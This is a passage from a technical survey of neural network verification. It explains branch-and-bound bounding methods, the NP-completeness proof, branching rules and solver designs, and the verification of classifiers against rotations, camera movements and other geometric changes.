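If d ≥ 0, the first neuron is active and h1 = d. The second neuron's input now ranges only from −0.1 to 0.1, where it previously ranged from −0.3 to 0.1. The upper edge of its triangle is therefore steeper and starts lower:

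h2 ≤ 0.5(d − 0.1) + 0.05 = 0.5d.

The margin is then at least 0.04 + d − 0.5d = 0.04 + 0.5d, which is never below 0.04 when d ≥ 0. Both cases are now proven, so the verifier returns unsat. It examined two cases, while an enumeration would list three linear pieces. The second neuron is still unstable when d ≥ 0, but the relaxation is good enough there to prove the case without splitting it further.

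### Enforcing a split with a multiplier

In the second case, the expression 0.04 + 0.5d is at least 0.04 only if d ≥ 0, but backward bound propagation ends by minimising an affine function over the whole square. At the corner where d = −0.2, the expression equals −0.06. The verifier could pass the condition d ≥ 0 to a linear programming solver, but that would be slow with thousands of cases.

β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound with a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0. For every image with d ≥ 0, the product βd is zero or positive, so subtracting it cannot raise the expression:

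margin ≥ 0.04 + 0.5d − βd = 0.04 + (0.5 − β)d.

The verifier can now minimise the right-hand side over the whole square, including the half where d is negative, and still get a valid bound for the case. The minimum is 0.04 − 0.2|0.5 − β|, which is −0.06 at β = 0. At β = 0.5 the term in d cancels and the bound rises to 0.04.

Each split adds one multiplier β, which enters the backward pass at the split neuron. The verifier raises the bound by gradient ascent on the multipliers β and the slopes α together. As with the slopes, every permitted value of β gives a sound bound. For a single condition, *Clip-and-Verify* finds the best β exactly, without gradient steps. The bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of β, so its maximum lies at β = 0 or at a point where some pixel's coefficient changes sign. The method sorts these points to find the maximum.

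The two-case proof also used a new range for the second neuron after the split, but recomputing all ranges for every case takes too long in a large network. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, existing implementations therefore keep their initial ranges and optimise only the final bound. In the example, the verifier would keep the old line h2 ≤ 0.25d + 0.05. The best bound would then be −0.01 in both cases, so the verifier would have to split the second neuron too, giving four cases. One of them, with d ≤ 0 and d ≥ 0.1, contains no images, so the verifier can discard it.

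*Clip-and-Verify* applies the multiplier to the hidden neurons too. Minimising d − 0.1 under the condition d ≥ 0 gives −0.1, the lower bound the shorter proof needs. In the paper's example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full new pass can take ten seconds per case, while updating the ranges from stored linear bounds takes 0.3 seconds.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

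Better bounds reduce the number of cases, but probably no method can keep that number small for every network. In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Bosman, Liu and colleagues note in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) that this holds even for common robustness properties.

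A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is such a problem. The certificate can be a list of which neurons are active and which are inactive, because solving a linear program shows in polynomial time whether some image in the region matches the list and has a margin of zero or less.

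An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. To prove that verification is this hard, it is enough to translate a problem already known to be so into a network. The usual choice is 3-SAT, which asks whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a set holds. Each clause has three alternatives, such as "a or not b or c". The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark consists of such translations, inspired by the constructions in the Reluplex paper.

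One way to build the network is to give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause "a or not b or c" becomes the neuron ReLU(b − a − c), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so when all inputs are exactly 0 or 1, it equals 1 only if every clause is true. Fractional inputs can also make this output 1, even if no assignment makes every clause true. For instance, if every input is 0.5, all clause neurons output 0. A second output detects fractional inputs by summing ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs, which is 0 if each input is exactly 0 or 1 and positive otherwise.

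The property file specifies an input for which the network's first output is at least 1 and its second is at most 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such solver exists. The network needs only one hidden layer, so restricting verification to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty.

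The theorem concerns the worst case and relies on networks whose weights are chosen to encode a logic puzzle, so it does not show that a given image classifier is hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a large test in which α,β-CROWN attempted 60,000 robustness problems from six CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It timed out on 2,994 of them, or 4.99%. These networks had been trained in a way that makes proofs easier, so ordinary networks would probably cause more timeouts. The timeout rate ranged from 1.32% to 14.33% across the networks, and at radius 2/255 it was more than twice as high for a wider version of one CIFAR-10 network as for the original.

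One image is enough to confirm a sat verdict, but no known certificate for unsat is always short. In branch and bound, the proof of unsat is the whole tree of cases, which can be exponentially large and therefore slow to check independently.

### Splitting neurons or pixels

A verifier can also divide the input region. Cutting the two-pixel square at x1 = 0.5 proves the property with one split too. In the left half, d is at most 0.1, so the second neuron is inactive and the margin is at least 0.04. In the right half, d ranges from −0.1 to 0.2. The upper line for the second neuron is (d + 0.1)/3, and a slope of α = 1/3 for the first neuron gives a bound of about 0.007.

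This works because each pixel has a large effect on d. If a neuron weights all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, halving the range of one value shrinks the neuron's input range by only 0.016%. Halving every value's range once would produce 2^3072 boxes. Image verifiers usually split on neurons instead, because splitting on a neuron completely removes its relaxation and constrains all the pixels it depends on.

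Input splitting is better suited to networks with few inputs, such as aircraft controllers with five inputs. It also doesn't depend on the type of nonlinear function, because every relaxation becomes tighter as the input box shrinks. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this form of the loop for control systems. Image properties with few parameters, such as the angle of a rotation, can also give the verifier a small space to divide.

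Smooth functions complicate neuron splitting. GenBaB, an extension of α,β-CROWN, splits a neuron's range at a chosen point s into z ≤ s and z ≥ s. A ReLU split at s = 0 is linear on each half, so it needs no further relaxation. For the functions inside a vision transformer, each half still needs a relaxation, though a tighter one, so the number of splits on a path has no fixed limit. On the vision transformer benchmark, *Clip-and-Verify* raised the share of proven problems from 59% to 61% and cut the average time per proof from 22.0 to 10.8 seconds.

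### Choosing the next neuron

In the two-pixel network, the verifier can split any neuron first without affecting the result, as long as it recomputes the ranges. In a large network, the choice can determine whether a proof finishes. If a split near the root has little effect on the bound, the verifier has to do nearly the same further proof for both cases.

BaBSR, a widely used rule, gives every unstable neuron a score that estimates how much splitting it would improve the final bound. The score is quick to compute because it uses quantities the verifier already has, but it is only a rough estimate. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), the standard rule in α,β-CROWN, uses these scores to select a few candidates. It then tries each candidate split, computes the new bounds and keeps the split that gives the best bounds.

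Davis and colleagues extended the trial to two levels of splits. Their method also gives higher scores to splits that help both sides. In one version, a split that stabilises *a* neurons on one side and *b* on the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that stabilises nine neurons on one side and one on the other therefore scores about 0.8, while one that stabilises five on each side scores about 2.3. Because the trials take time, the method uses them only for the first five rounds of splitting, then returns to the ordinary rule.

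On image problems that α,β-CROWN could prove only by splitting, the longer trials reduced solving time by 15% to 24% on average and produced two more proofs. In Marabou, an older verifier that runs on ordinary processors, the number of problems solved in a benchmark called NAP rose from 30 to 47, the largest gain in the paper. On four MNIST networks, the change in the number solved ranged from −3 to +11 out of 500 problems. The trials help mainly on hard problems. One easy problem took 2.48 seconds with them and 0.22 without, while a hard one from a benchmark on computer systems took 66 seconds instead of 538.

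### Many cases at once

Every case uses the same weight matrices and differs only in its bounds and fixed neurons, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once with the same matrix operations. The control tutorial reports tens of thousands at a time. The pseudocode above removes one case from the list per round, but a real implementation removes a large batch.

This favours simple bounds over tight ones. Linear programming gives tighter bounds for a case but runs mostly on ordinary processors. *Clip-and-Verify* compared its own method for updating bounds with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, inside the same branch-and-bound loop. Even when limited to ten iterations, Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, compared with 0.0028 seconds for the paper's method on a graphics processor, at similar accuracy. Brix and colleagues report that every team in the competition used only ordinary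 processors in 2020, while the three best teams of 2022 all used graphics processors.

### Mixed-integer programming and cutting planes

Mixed-integer programming leaves the search to a general solver. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u and output h, it needs one variable a that is either 0 or 1:

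- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

With a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z. With a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. The affine layers are linear equations, so the solver can find the exact minimum of the margin.

The solver does this with its own branch and bound. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which yields the triangle from the previous section, and then fixes the variables one by one. Tight ranges l and u help here too. α,β-CROWN uses this method for smaller networks after computing the ranges with α-CROWN. *SART* (2026) reformulates the neurons so that the program needs fewer whole-number variables. It reports a timeout rate 7% to 22% lower and a running time 33.9% to 58.3% shorter than those of MIPVerify, an established verifier of this type.

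GCP-CROWN takes its cutting planes from mixed-integer solvers. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that these solvers scale poorly, so large networks get no benefit from their cuts. Their own method, BICCOS, instead derives cuts from cases the verifier has already proven. Suppose it has proven the case where neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive. Any remaining counterexample must then satisfy a₁ + (1 − a₂) ≤ 1, where aᵢ is 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. If the proof did not need every split, the verifier can leave the unnecessary ones out of the inequality, which then also excludes cases in other branches.

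### Learning from contradictions

Solvers for logical formulas have long used a similar idea called conflict-driven clause learning, which NeuralSAT applies to networks. The program treats "neuron i is active" as a statement that can be true or false, and chooses values for these statements step by step. After each choice, a second component uses bounds and linear programs to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If not, NeuralSAT identifies which choices ruled it out and stores a clause that forbids this combination for the rest of the search.

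In the two-pixel network, neuron 2 is never active without neuron 1. A solver that tries "1 inactive, 2 active" finds a contradiction and learns the clause "1 active or 2 inactive". Whenever it later assumes that neuron 1 is inactive, it can use the clause to conclude that neuron 2 is inactive too, without computing new bounds. This saves almost nothing with two neurons, but in a large tree one clause can remove many branches.

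*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) looks for such clauses deliberately. Its method fixes one neuron at a time, checks which others become stable, and stores these implications in a graph that the verifier can use during the search.

Facts learned on one problem can also help with the next. To find the largest radius at which an image is robust, a verifier has to solve a series of problems with different values of ε. A combination of neuron states that is impossible in a large ball is also impossible in a smaller one around the same image, so learned clauses remain valid when the radius shrinks. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) passes conflicts from query to query in such a search. Bosman and colleagues instead start the solver from its earlier solutions after a change to the radius, the image or the network. They report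 that this shortened running times in most cases and let the solver finish some problems that it could not finish from scratch within the time limit.

Marabou is also an SMT-based method. It searches for values that satisfy all the linear constraints and adds up how far they violate the ReLU equations. This total is called the sum of infeasibilities. If it reaches zero, the values describe a real counterexample. Otherwise, Marabou can split on the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total.

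### Exact star sets

Exact star-set analysis also splits at unstable neurons, but it works from the first layer to the last. For the two-pixel network, it ends with three stars, one for each linear piece. Branch and bound can split neurons in any layer and stops splitting a case once its bound is positive, whereas a purely exact analysis continues until it reaches the output.

To avoid most of this work, NNV runs its approximations first, and nnenum, another competition tool based on star sets, combines several levels of abstraction while remaining complete.

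### How the tools combine these methods

The table describes the designs as the developers described them in the competition reports by Kaulen and colleagues and by Ladner and colleagues. The description of Marabou instead follows Davis and colleagues.

| Tool | Bounds | How it splits | Main hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | optimised linear bounds, cutting planes | neurons or inputs; mixed-integer programs for small networks | graphics processor |
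| NeuralSAT | abstraction and linear programs | neurons, with clause learning | graphics processor |
| PyRAT | several kinds of zonotope | inputs for small networks, neurons for larger ReLU networks | either |
| CORA | zonotopes, with removal of safe inputs | inputs and neurons together | graphics processor |
| NNV | star sets | neurons, by exact star sets | ordinary processor |
| nnenum | star sets and simpler enclosures | neurons, by exact star sets | ordinary processor |
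| Marabou | SMT-style constraint solving | neurons | ordinary processor |

NNV also has a statistical method for networks too large for star sets. It gives only probabilistic guarantees, which are weaker than the proofs discussed here.

### How much recent improvements add

*Clip-and-Verify* compares several versions of α,β-CROWN on the same hardware. The table below shows how many robustness properties each version proved. The last column gives the paper's upper bound on how many any verifier could prove.

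| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | *Clip-and-Verify* with β-CROWN | *Clip-and-Verify* with BICCOS | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 (CIFAR-10) | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 residual network | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

BICCOS helps most on the small oval22 networks, while narrowing the hidden ranges helps more on the larger CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks. Together, the two methods settled 12 of the 49 CIFAR-100 properties that β-CROWN had left open. The paper's most striking figure, a 96% reduction in the number of cases, comes from a control benchmark with six inputs.

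On some image networks, verifiers still leave many images undecided. On CNN-B-Adv, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the best combination proved 51.5% of the test images robust at radius 2/255, up from 47% with β-CROWN alone. The upper bound on the robust share was 65%, so 13.5% of the images had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

### Settings and tuning

A verifier of this kind has many settings, including the number of attack restarts, the number of gradient steps, the batch size and the branching rule. Brix and colleagues report that these settings can significantly affect performance, and that users who don't know a tool in detail may find it hard to choose them. The competition let teams choose different settings for each benchmark, so its results show how a tool can perform when its developers tune it. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no such tuning.

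In automated configuration, a program chooses a verifier's settings by trying many on sample problems and keeping those that work best. The doctoral thesis *Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification* applied this method to verifiers based on mixed-integer programming. It concludes that they are sensitive to their settings and that automated configuration can greatly improve them, as can portfolios, which combine configurations with different strengths. Kaulen and Hoos studied the same problem for α,β-CROWN in a 2026 paper, which Ladner and colleagues cite when noting that modern verifiers are complex to configure.

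Tuning also complicates comparisons between algorithms. A new branching rule that cuts running time by 20% under one configuration may help less under a better one, because easier changes to the settings could already have removed some of the wasted work.

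## Rotations, camera movement and other changes with few parameters

Rotating a CIFAR-10 photograph can change all 3,072 of its colour values, but the angle alone determines every change. As the angle runs from −10 to 10 degrees, the rotated images trace a curve through pixel space. A norm ball fits this curve poorly, so verifiers describe the region by the angle instead. Bound propagation needs a region with flat sides, so verifiers must deal with the curve's bends before the network's first layer.

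### From an angle to pixel values

To rotate an image, a program works backwards. For each pixel position in the new image, it computes which point of the old image lands there. With positions measured from the centre, the pixel at (i, j) of an image rotated by θ takes its value from the point

(i cos θ + j sin θ, −i sin θ + j cos θ).

Cohen and colleagues use this inverse map for rotations and similar maps for scaling, shearing and translation. Rotation moves the pixels farthest from the centre the most. A corner pixel of a 32 × 32 image is 21.9 pixels from the centre, so a 10-degree rotation moves it about 3.8 pixels. The same rotation moves the four pixels around the centre only 0.12 pixels.

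The computed point usually falls between pixels, so the program interpolates. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, where each pixel's weight is (1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance). If the point is 0.3 to the right of one pixel and 0.2 below it, that pixel gets a weight of 0.56 and the other three get 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06. Points outside the old image receive a padding value, usually black. Finally, the program changes brightness by addition and contrast by multiplication.

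The new pixel value varies continuously with the angle, but its slope can jump when the point crosses into a different group of four pixels. Between crossings, the value depends on sines and cosines of the angle and their products.

Interpolation is also a simplification. A camera that turns takes a new picture of the scene, which will generally differ a little from the interpolated image. A proof about rotation covers the interpolated images and may not cover the pictures a turned camera would take.

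### Why separate pixel intervals are loose

The simplest flat-sided region is a box with one interval per pixel, but a box ignores how pixel values depend on each other. For example, shifting a row of three pixels with the values 1, 0, 1 by t pixels, with t between 0 and 0.5, changes the first two values to 1 − t and t, which always sum to 1. The box lets the first value range from 0.5 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.5 independently, so it allows sums from 0.5 to 1.5.

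Suppose a network computes the margin as the sum of these two values minus 0.9. The true margin is 0.1 for every shift, but the lowest margin in the box is −0.4, so the proof fails. Dividing the range of t into pieces of width w narrows the sums the intervals allow to between 1 − w and 1 + w, so six equal pieces are enough to prove the property. In a real image with hundreds of moving pixels, these errors add up and the pieces may have to be extremely small.

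### DeepG

DeepG (Balunović et al., 2019) bounds each pixel's value from below and above with linear functions of the angle. For shifts up to 0.5, the functions 1 − t and t describe the row exactly. Substituting them into the margin gives 1 − t + t − 0.9. The t terms cancel, so the verifier finds the true minimum of 0.1 without splitting.

Shifts of up to 2 pixels are harder because the first value follows the V-shaped curve |1 − t|, falling from 1 to 0 at t = 1 and then rising back to 1. DeepG finds a lower line for such a curve in three steps.

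DeepG first samples the pixel's value at t = 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Among all lines that stay at or below these samples, it chooses the one with the smallest average distance to them, the horizontal line at 0.5. This line is not yet a valid lower bound, because the pixel's value falls to 0 between the samples.

DeepG then computes a Lipschitz constant L for the residual, which is the pixel's value minus the line. The residual never changes by more than L per unit of the parameter. Here L = 1. For a real image, DeepG bounds the slope over all the groups of pixels that the moving point may cross. An overestimate of L only loosens the result, but an underestimate could make it unsound.

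The last step shifts the line until it is a valid bound everywhere. Dividing the range from 0 to 2 into four equal parts gives the midpoints 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, where the lowest residual is −0.25. Every point is within 0.25 of a midpoint, so the residual can fall by at most another 0.25, to −0.5. Lowering the line by 0.5 therefore gives the valid bound 0. With only one part, the same calculation would lower the line to −1, which is useless because pixel values cannot be negative.

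In general, this shift exceeds the necessary one by at most L times half the width of a part. DeepG keeps halving the part with the lowest guaranteed residual until the error is below a chosen tolerance. It repeats the procedure for the upper line and for every pixel.

The verifier can treat the resulting functions as an extra layer in front of the network. Backward bound propagation then continues past the pixels and produces a linear function of the angle, whose minimum lies at one end of the angle's range.

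### Tighter bounds and faster ones

Semantify-NN (2020) also puts the transformation in front of the network, but expresses it as a series of ordinary operations, such as sines, absolute values and maxima, that an existing verifier can bound one by one. The errors of the separate steps accumulate, whereas DeepG bounds the whole computation from angle to pixel value at once. Cohen and colleagues left Semantify-NN out of their experiments because earlier work had found it less precise than DeepG and slower than a newer interval method.

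*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents the Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV), an interval method designed for graphics processors. FGV returns to bounding each pixel with one interval and makes up for the loose bounds by dividing the parameter range into very many pieces. It is fast because the interpolation weights depend only on the transformation and the image size, so FGV computes them once for a whole batch of images. It also stores only the non-zero weights, since typically more than 99% are zero.

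*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses several lines for each bound instead of one. The lower bound is the maximum of its lines, and the upper bound is the minimum of its lines. For example, on the curve |1 − t| with t from 0 to 2, any single lower line has to pass through or below the tip of the V, so the area between it and the upper bound of 1 is at least 2. Using the two lines 1 − t and t − 1 as the lower bound follows the V exactly and reduces the area to 1.

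The enclosed region is still convex, so it cannot follow a curve with several peaks and valleys. The gain from using two lines per bound instead of one also depends on the network. For a small convolutional network and a rotation parameter of 10 degrees, Batten and colleagues proved 48% of 50 MNIST images robust with two lines and 20% with one, without dividing the range. For a two-layer network and a parameter of 5 degrees, the rates were 28% and 26%.

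Their comparison with DeepG is harder to interpret because they also used a stronger verifier, the mixed-integer program VENUS. On a CIFAR-10 network with combined rotation and shearing, the published rate for DeepG was 54.2%. With VENUS, single lines reached 65.0%, and the extra lines added one percentage point.

Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, keeps DeepG's single lines but removes its slow iterative steps. The best line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise it could move closer to all of them. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample as the point of contact. The samples on either side limit the slope, and a short formula gives the best slope within those limits. A graphics processor can do this for all pixels at once.

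For the shift, Super-DeepG divides the range into equal parts from the start instead of repeatedly halving the worst part. To guarantee a tolerance ε on a range of width w, it needs at least Lw/(2ε) parts, where L bounds how fast a pixel's residual can change. In one MNIST configuration, L was 29 per radian, so a residual could change by about half the brightness range within one degree. With ε = 0.001, a one-degree interval needs about 250 parts.

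The table gives results on the first 100 test images for two networks trained on adversarial examples. Without rotation, the MNIST network classified 98% of these images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 74%. Each method divided the angle range into pieces, and "Interval" is the width of each piece. Batten and colleagues published the piecewise-linear result, and Cohen and colleagues measured the others.

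| Network and rotation | Method | Interval | Proven robust | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, −30° to 30° | DeepG | 1° | 98% | 210.72 |
| MNIST, −30° to 30° | piecewise-linear | 6° | 91% | 28.3 |
| MNIST, −30° to 30° | FGV | 0.0025° | 70% | 2.81 |
| MNIST, −30° to 30° | Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, −10° to 10° | DeepG | 1° | 65% | 2,389.70 |
| CIFAR-10, −10° to 10° | FGV | 0.00002° | 23% | 44.40 |
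| CIFAR-10, −10° to 10° | Super-DeepG | 1° | 65% | 1.90 |

The claim that Super-DeepG is up to 526 times faster than DeepG comes from the first and fourth rows. Part of this speedup is due to hardware, because Super-DeepG ran on a GPU and DeepG on a 20-core CPU. Cohen and colleagues also note that DeepG ran more slowly on their machine than in its original paper. For the same CIFAR-10 rotation and the same rate of 65%, Yang and colleagues measured 78.18 seconds per image for DeepG, about ten times the 7.58 seconds that Super-DeepG needed with settings matched to DeepG's. Cohen and colleagues' own measurement of DeepG gives a factor of 315. The two DeepG runs may have used different settings, so neither factor isolates the effect of the new algorithm.

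FGV does much better on networks trained with its own bounds. On such an MNIST network, Cohen and colleagues found that FGV proved 94.2% of the images robust in 0.0020 seconds each, while Super-DeepG proved 94.3% in 0.17 seconds each. Yang and colleagues conclude that training a network for certification and then using a fast, imprecise verifier is more effective than applying precise bounds to an ordinary network. Only someone who can retrain the network can use the first approach.

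Their most practical example is a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. For rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, the proven range of steering angles was 5.43 degrees wide on average after training with FGV. For an ordinarily trained network it was 180 degrees wide, so it excluded no steering angle.

### Dividing the range

All these methods divide the angle range into pieces, and an image counts as robust only if the proof succeeds on every piece. Smaller pieces help because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. On the MNIST network in the table, Super-DeepG proved 86% of the images robust with ten pieces of 6 degrees. With 60 pieces of 1 degree it proved 98%, which is every image the network classifies correctly. Computing the shift with up to 25,000 parts instead of 250 made almost no difference.

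Batten and colleagues object that splitting the parameter range requires a separate verifier call for each piece, which takes too long if the verifier solves a mixed-integer program. Adding lines to the bounds requires only a few more small optimisation problems and one verifier call. Splitting becomes more practical when a graphics processor computes the bounds quickly. With intervals of 6 degrees for both methods, the piecewise-linear method verified 91% of images and Super-DeepG verified 86%, but Super-DeepG was fast enough to use smaller intervals, and with those it verified more images than the piecewise-linear method.

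In practice, using smaller pieces does not always raise a method's verification rate. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, FGV's rate stayed at 23% when Cohen and colleagues cut the interval to 0.000002 degrees, which gives ten million pieces and takes 443 seconds per image. In exact arithmetic, the bounds would keep improving until FGV could verify every robust image. Rounding may be part of the reason why this did not happen. If the program stores angles in radians, an interval this small near 10 degrees spans only about two neighbouring 32-bit numbers.

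Larger images are even harder to verify. A TinyImageNet network with no special training for geometric changes classified 59% of the images correctly. Super-DeepG proved 18% robust to rotations of up to 5 degrees either way, using intervals of 0.02 degrees, while FGV reached 10% before it ran out of memory. For scaling and shearing, the two methods were within one percentage point of each other.

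### Several parameters at once

Transformations can be combined, for instance by rotating an image, scaling it and then changing its contrast. Each operation adds a parameter, so the curve through pixel space becomes a surface or a higher-dimensional shape, and the bounds become planes instead of lines. With d parameters, Super-DeepG tests planes that pass through d + 1 samples. This is manageable because, with four parameters, ten samples allow only 252 choices.

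The shifting step grows much faster with the number of parameters. If each parameter's range has 250 parts, two parameters give 62,500 combinations and four give about 3.9 billion. The number of pieces passed to the verifier grows in the same way. Published tests with several parameters therefore use small ranges. Yang and colleagues combined scaling by up to 1%, rotation by up to 1 degree, a contrast change of up to 1% and a brightness change of up to 0.001 on CIFAR-10. FGV proved 42.3% of the test images robust, and DeepG proved 43% of 100 images robust on a different network.

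A vector-field deformation gives every pixel its own small displacement. It can describe a crumpled sign or distortion from hot air, but it needs two parameters per pixel, or 2,048 for a 32 × 32 image. Dividing the ranges of that many parameters is impractical, so a verifier has to rely on bounds over the whole region.

Deformations also need a limit on how differently neighbouring pixels can move. In the row 1, 0, 1, suppose the first pixel takes its value from a point t₁ to its right and the second from a point t₂ to its right. Their new values are 1 − t₁ and t₂. If t₁ and t₂ are independent, the sum of these values can again be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. If the displacements may differ by at most γ, the sum stays between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. This smoothness condition is linear in the displacements, so a verifier that accepts linear constraints can use it.

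### Homographies and camera position

When a camera turns sideways or moves towards a sign, the near side of the sign grows more than the far side. No combination of rotation, scaling, shearing and translation reproduces this, because they all keep parallel lines parallel. For a flat surface, the correct transformation between two camera positions is a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix H. Multiplying H by (u, v, 1), where (u, v) is a point's position in the first image, gives three numbers. Dividing the first two by the third produces the perspective effect and gives the point's position in the second image.

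Durand and colleagues compute the matrix from the camera's movement:

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹.

K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R is the rotation, and t is the change in position. The vector n is perpendicular to the surface, and d is the surface's distance from the camera. The formula assumes that nothing blocks the view of the surface and that software has already corrected any lens distortion.

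A sideways turn by an angle ψ, called yaw, shows what changes in the calculation. Suppose a pixel's column corresponds to a line of sight at an angle φ from the camera's axis. After the turn, the pixel takes its value from the column at

u₀ = x_c + f tan(φ + ψ),

where f is the focal length in pixels and x_c the central column. The tangent grows without limit as φ + ψ approaches 90 degrees, so no Lipschitz constant exists there. Durand and colleagues found that this happens only at turns of 72 degrees or more in their problems, far outside the ranges they verify. Within those ranges they derive where the slope is greatest and then fit and shift piecewise-linear bounds as Batten and colleagues do.

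The yaw formula holds for any scene, flat or not, because the camera only turns. When the camera changes position, near objects shift more than distant ones, so a homography is exact only for a single plane. Homographies therefore suit traffic signs, road markings and runways better than streets with pedestrians.

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the competition with 100 images per dataset. GTSRB is the set of German traffic signs.

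| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (around the viewing direction), 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down), 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (sideways), 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |

The proven share is highest for roll, which is equivalent to an ordinary rotation of the image, a change that training data often include. The share falls quickly as the movement grows. On MNIST, it drops from 76% for a yaw of up to 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, the share was 34% with black padding and 42% when the program filled the gap by reflecting the image, so some failures come from the black border rather than the change of view.

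These percentages are lower limits on robustness. VENUS is a complete verifier, but it works on a region slightly larger than the set of images the camera could produce, so a proof may fail because of an image that no angle could produce. On the traffic signs, 178 problems also timed out. The angles depend on a focal length that Durand and colleagues had to estimate, because the datasets don't record one.

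A case study on aircraft landing is somewhat less artificial. The network detects whether the runway is visible, which helps the pilot choose between continuing the approach and going around. Durand and colleagues proved that its answer does not change for 16% of test images under movements of 10 centimetres and for 1% under rotations of 1 degree. An aircraft on approach moves far more than that between two video frames. The network was not trained for robustness, and these results are a reason to do so.

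### MetaRoom and very small movements

Scenes that are not flat need a three-dimensional model. According to Durand and colleagues, earlier work on camera movement used a point cloud (a list of measured points in space) and smoothed classifiers with statistical guarantees. The competition's camera-movement benchmark, MetaRoom, requires deterministic proofs instead. Ladner and colleagues list 100 networks for this benchmark, each with 466,000 to 7.4 million parameters and one property to verify.

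The movements are tiny, about 10⁻⁵ metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees. If a camera has a 90-degree field of view and produces an image 64 pixels wide, turning it by that angle shifts the centre of the image by about 0.00014 pixels. Even at a sharp edge between black and white, a pixel's value then changes by about 0.00014 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is roughly one twenty-eighth of a brightness step in an 8-bit file, so most stored pictures would not change at all.

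The tools reportedly solved 99 of the 100 instances in 2026. This shows that verifiers can process networks of this size with regions derived from camera movement, but it is very little evidence of how a network would perform on a robot whose camera shakes. If each proof covers 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees on either side of a starting angle, covering a range of one degree takes 2,000 proofs, and covering one metre takes 50,000. Wider regions would need fewer proofs, but their bounds would be looser and the success rate would probably fall, as it does for homographies.

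### Controllers that act on images

For a robot or a car, the label of one image matters less than what happens after the network acts on it. A visual controller takes an image and returns an action, such as a force or a steering angle. The action changes the system's state, which produces a new image for the controller, and the loop repeats. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) computes a set that contains every state the system can reach within a given number of steps.

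A single rotation of the whole image cannot describe a scene whose objects move differently. An example is Acrobot, a standard control problem with two linked arms, where two angles determine the whole image. The first arm rotates by an angle θ₁ around a fixed point. The second rotates by θ₂ and also travels with the end of the first, so its image moves by (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the first arm's length in pixels.

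Estornell and colleagues give each arm its own small image Y and a mask α, which is 1 where the arm covers the background and 0 elsewhere. DeepG's method yields linear bounds on both after they move. The full picture is then

Y₀(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + α₁Y₁(1 − α₂) + α₂Y₂,

where Y₀ is the background and the second arm is in front. The formula multiplies uncertain quantities, as attention does in a vision transformer, so the products need further bounds.

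The verifier passes the image bounds through the controller to get a range of actions, then passes those actions through the equations of motion to get a range of next states. The next step starts from that range. Loose image bounds therefore enlarge the later sets of states, which in turn produce looser image bounds.

The benchmarks are simulations of Acrobot, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, where the masks and formulas can describe everything in the controller's input images. A real camera also records shadows, reflections and objects missing from the model, and the proof does not cover them.

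### Regions defined by a generative model

Changes such as rain, ageing paint or a different person's handwriting have no formula like the one for rotation, but a generative model can learn them from examples. The model is a network G that turns a short vector z into an image. Joining it to a classifier f gives a single network f(G(z)), and the verifier has to prove the property for all z in a small box. Since G consists of ordinary layers, the verifier needs no new algorithm to bound the pixels.

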